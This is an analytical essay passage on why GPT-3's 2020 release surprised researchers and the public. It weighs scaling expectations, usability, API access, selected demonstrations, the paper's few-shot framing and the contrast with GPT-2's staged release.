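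The best-known sceptical article came in August. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had asked OpenAI for research access and had not received it, so a colleague who did have access ran their tests. In Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) they describe a prompt about a thirsty person with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another story it sent a lawyer to court in a bathing suit. Marcus had reported the same kinds of failure in GPT-2, and the two concluded that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". (The factor of a hundred applies to the parameters. GPT-3's text collection was about 50 times the size of GPT-2's.)

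Their tests could show that GPT-3 still made a type of mistake, but not how often. In notes published with the full list of experiments, they said that they had designed the questions to be hard. They had also first tried the questions on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it answered sensibly, but kept no record of the ones they dropped. Even if GPT-3 failed half as often as GPT-2, these tests would not have revealed it.

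Marcus and Davis also found that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they reworded it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They gave this little weight because a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Gwern, by contrast, argued in *GPT-3 Creative Writing* that a failure may only reflect a bad prompt, so what matters is whether any prompt works. Gwern's rule is the right one for finding out what the model has learned, but someone who wants medical advice from it needs Marcus and Davis's.

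Gwern's rule also changes how to interpret one result that others later used as evidence of a threshold. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 scored no better than guessing on Word in Context, but Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score above 70%. If so, the ability did not require a model as large as PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

Synced reported on 7 December that the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2020 award recipients* (2020) lists it as one of three winners. One reviewer had recommended it for the prize and wrote that the work "redefines what we thought was possible" (NeurIPS, 2020). The summary of the reviews, NeurIPS's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners Meta Review* (2020), acknowledges that GPT-3 trailed the best systems on most tasks, and identifies the novelty as its strong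 scores on such varied tasks with few or no examples. The award shows that specialists came to value the paper highly, but it is weaker evidence that they would have done so without the summer's excitement, since the reviewing took place between May and December.

### Many researchers expected the gains to shrink

One explanation of the shock is that people had expected scaling to stop producing gains. Brown and colleagues quoted Bisk and colleagues as saying it would, and Gwern had thought the curves were starting to bend. Kokotajlo wrote in comments on nostalgebraist's post that he had known larger transformers kept improving, but "deep down" had thought that some catch he didn't know of would soon end the improvement.

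In *Imitating Imitation*, the philosopher Blunt wrote that GPT-3 was impressive because "we expect diminishing returns", yet its performance was still improving at "essentially a linear rate" as it grew. However, the LAMBADA record shows that each added parameter brought a smaller gain, and only the gain per doubling in size held up. Part of the surprise therefore came from mistaking the gain per doubling for the gain per parameter.

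Not everyone had been pessimistic. According to a participant in the 2021 debates, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had overestimated progress on the Penn Treebank in 2019, mostly because of the question's wording, and in early 2020 generally expected much larger models. OpenAI had bet a great deal of money that the curves would hold.

Timing is the bigger problem for this explanation. Anyone who had expected a plateau could have seen in May that there wasn't one, yet by Gwern's account few people reacted. Most of those who shared demonstrations in July probably had no view on scaling curves. The expectation of a plateau explains well why a few specialists changed their minds when they read the paper, but it explains little of the public's reaction.

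### A model worth a few tries

GPT-3 may also have crossed the line from useless to usable. The benchmark scores give this some support, most clearly in translation, but GPT-3 was still behind the best systems on most tasks.

Early users measured usability more roughly, by how much output they had to throw away. Willison (2020) quotes the data scientist Max Woolf, who judged that 30 to 40% of the tweets GPT-3 wrote for him were funny enough to use, compared with 5 to 10% for GPT-2. Woolf added that a tool that fails 60 to 70% of the time is unfit for a commercial product. Gwern kept a similar count for poetry.

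| Model | Poems Gwern read to find a good one |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | A few hundred |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | About 5, perhaps 3 |

He had fine-tuned the GPT-2 models on poetry, while GPT-3 had only a prompt, so the comparison favors GPT-2. If "a few hundred" means 300 and "50 to 100" means 75, the number of poems to read fell by about a third with each doubling of parameters, both within the GPT-2 family and from GPT-2 to GPT-3. These are one man's impressions, and other readings of his ranges would put the decline within the GPT-2 family anywhere from 17% to 43% per doubling. Still, they give no sign of a jump ahead of the trend, even on the kind of writing that he thought benchmarks missed.

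A steady trend could produce a very uneven public reaction. Suppose 100 newcomers each ask for five poems and share any good one. If one poem in 75 is good, about 6 or 7 of the newcomers will have something to share, but if one in five is good, about 67 will. A person can discard four bad poems in a few minutes but will not read through 74. Rao similarly suggested that the real magic was GPT-3 together with a human who picks the results.

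The explanation fits poems, jokes and web layouts, where a user can see at a glance whether the result is good. It fits factual questions badly because, as Dale pointed out, a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell GPT-3's right answers from its wrong ones, however few are wrong.

### A prompt in place of a dataset

With the API, people could try a new task by typing a description or a few examples, without fine-tuning a model. According to Rao, some of the loudest enthusiasts had never written an app and now saw a way to make one. Gwern called writing these prompts "prompt programming" and compared it to coaching a very clever cat, which can do the trick but sometimes won't.

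By 22 September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API, according to its announcement *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (2020). Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that the model was generating 4.5 billion words a day across more than 300 apps. These company figures indicate high demand and heavy use, but they do not measure how many users lacked training in machine learning.

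The strongest evidence for this explanation is the timing. GPT-3's abilities stayed the same between May and July, but by July outsiders could try it and post the results. Access alone was not enough, though. Anyone with the technical skill had been able to download and prompt the full GPT-2 since November 2019, which was far more open than GPT-3's waiting list. But GPT-2 needed many more attempts for each good result, and its users had to find a computer to run it on.

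Most people who were impressed in July had no access either. They saw demonstrations by the few who did, and Rao warned that many of the videos showed selected results. He thought OpenAI had been clever to let invited users do its advertising. In 2021 Barnett similarly suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people because OpenAI was good at marketing. Gwern answered that the company had put a paper online without even tweeting about it, and Barnett withdrew the word "marketing". Gwern is right about the paper's release in May, but Rao may be right about the demonstrations in July. OpenAI said it was limiting access so that it could respond to misuse, though from outside this could have looked the same as limiting access for publicity.

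### Writing that no benchmark scored

Gwern thought people had to read GPT-3's output to appreciate it, and the press coverage suggests that the output was indeed what moved them. Of the eight headlines on Dale's list, four are about a machine that writes like a person, and none mentions learning from examples. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, said the "almost accidental" discovery that GPT-3 could sort of write code gave him "a slight shiver".

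But fluency alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-2 had already written fluent text that journalists printed. Dale recalls that in 2019 the New Yorker published an article with GPT-2's contributions alongside the writer's own, and the Economist had GPT-2 answer a youth essay question on climate change for a panel of judges. The GPT-3 paper also included samples and reported that people could barely tell its news articles from human ones, but this attracted little notice in May. The variety of GPT-3's output seems a better explanation, since within a few weeks the same model produced layouts, guitar tabs, parodies and legal paraphrases, and each user found a new use for it.

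Selection made GPT-3's writing look better than it was. When the Guardian published an essay by GPT-3 under a headline saying that a robot wrote the entire article, the editors explained in a note that the model had written eight essays and that they had combined the best parts. Dale called this disingenuous and thought that would be obvious to anyone who had looked through rejected outputs.

### One large step in public

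Other groups had built larger models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but few outsiders had tried generating text with them. The GPT models that the public could use had grown gradually before GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, each 1 to 1.5 doublings larger than the last. GPT-3 came seven months later and was 6.8 doublings larger than the largest GPT-2.

A single large increase in model size can make abilities that emerge at different sizes seem to arrive together. Suppose OpenAI had first released its 13-billion-parameter model. The alarm about machine writing might have started then, because that model's news articles were already nearly as convincing as the largest model's. But it got nearly all three-digit sums wrong, so arithmetic would probably not have drawn attention until the next model. Instead, the public encountered both abilities in the same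 summer.

People who had seen the intermediate models still reacted differently to GPT-3. Gwern had used several sizes of GPT-2 and still called GPT-3 qualitatively different. He felt that the improvement was larger than the one from the 345-million to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. A steady trend would produce that result, since the step to GPT-3 covered more than three times as many doublings in size. nostalgebraist also knew GPT-2 well but thought GPT-3 was more of the same. The size of the step made a strong reaction more likely, but how people interpreted it depended on what they already believed about GPT-2.

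### What the title promised

OpenAI titled the GPT-2 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and the GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The second title presents one way of using the model as the main finding. The introduction supports this with a chart in which average few-shot accuracy on 42 benchmarks rises faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy. Brown and colleagues warn that the average is not a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

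nostalgebraist objected to exactly this. If the paper had covered only text prediction, writing quality and zero-shot tests, he said, he would have had less to complain about. In his view it "touts" few-shot learning as an exciting ability that only properly emerges at the new size. He expected the name GPT-3 to create hype as well, because people would assume that the step from GPT-2 was as big as the one before it. Another commenter had taken the name to mean "like GPT-2, except one more", and thought that this was about what OpenAI had delivered.

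The framing clearly influenced specialists. The NeurIPS reviewer who recommended the prize singled out the distinction between zero-, one- and few-shot learning, and the summary of the reviews identified it as the paper's novelty. But Rao thought the paper's wording also gave researchers a reason to dismiss it, since Brown and colleagues wrote that they had used the same model and architecture as GPT-2. He compared those researchers to himself in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and he took a year or more to recognize the shift. The title had been public since May, so it can't explain the crowd that arrived in July.

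### Which model shocked whom

OpenAI drew immediate attention in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". Critics called this a publicity stunt. Dale says he doesn't know whether publicity was part of the plan, but he thinks later interviews with Altman suggest that the company was serious about releasing its models responsibly.

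| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | Paper and blog post, February 2019 | Paper only, May 2020 |
| Who could use it | Anyone, in stages: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, 1.5 billion in November | Approved applicants, through the API, from June 2020 |
| What first drew wide attention | OpenAI's refusal to release it | Users' demonstrations |
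| Early complaint | The danger was hype | The abilities were hype |

GPT-2's staged release made its abilities less surprising. Journalists heard about the danger in February, but people outside OpenAI could not test the full model until nine months later, when it was no longer news. With GPT-3, the public saw the model's abilities before most of the commentary.

GPT-2 seems to have made the stronger impression on people who already worked closely with language models. nostalgebraist considered GPT-2 the real advance. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-2 "was shocking" and that GPT-3 was a further shock in the same direction. GPT-3 had a greater effect on researchers who had doubted scaling, and on developers, investors and journalists who had never given a language model a task of their own. In February 2021, MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-3 had captured the public's imagination "unlike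 any AI since" AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, or Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Marcus was unimpressed by both models for the same reasons.

Gwern, who did more than most to publicise GPT-3, underestimated its effect on other laboratories. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of it, let alone start an arms race. By 2022 DeepMind had trained Gopher and Google had trained PaLM, both larger than GPT-3.

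Later accounts describe GPT-3's arrival differently. Gwern's essay now directs readers to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario co-written by Kokotajlo, but it still presents GPT-3's ability to learn from examples as unpredicted by the scaling curves. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the suddenness of such abilities as disputed.
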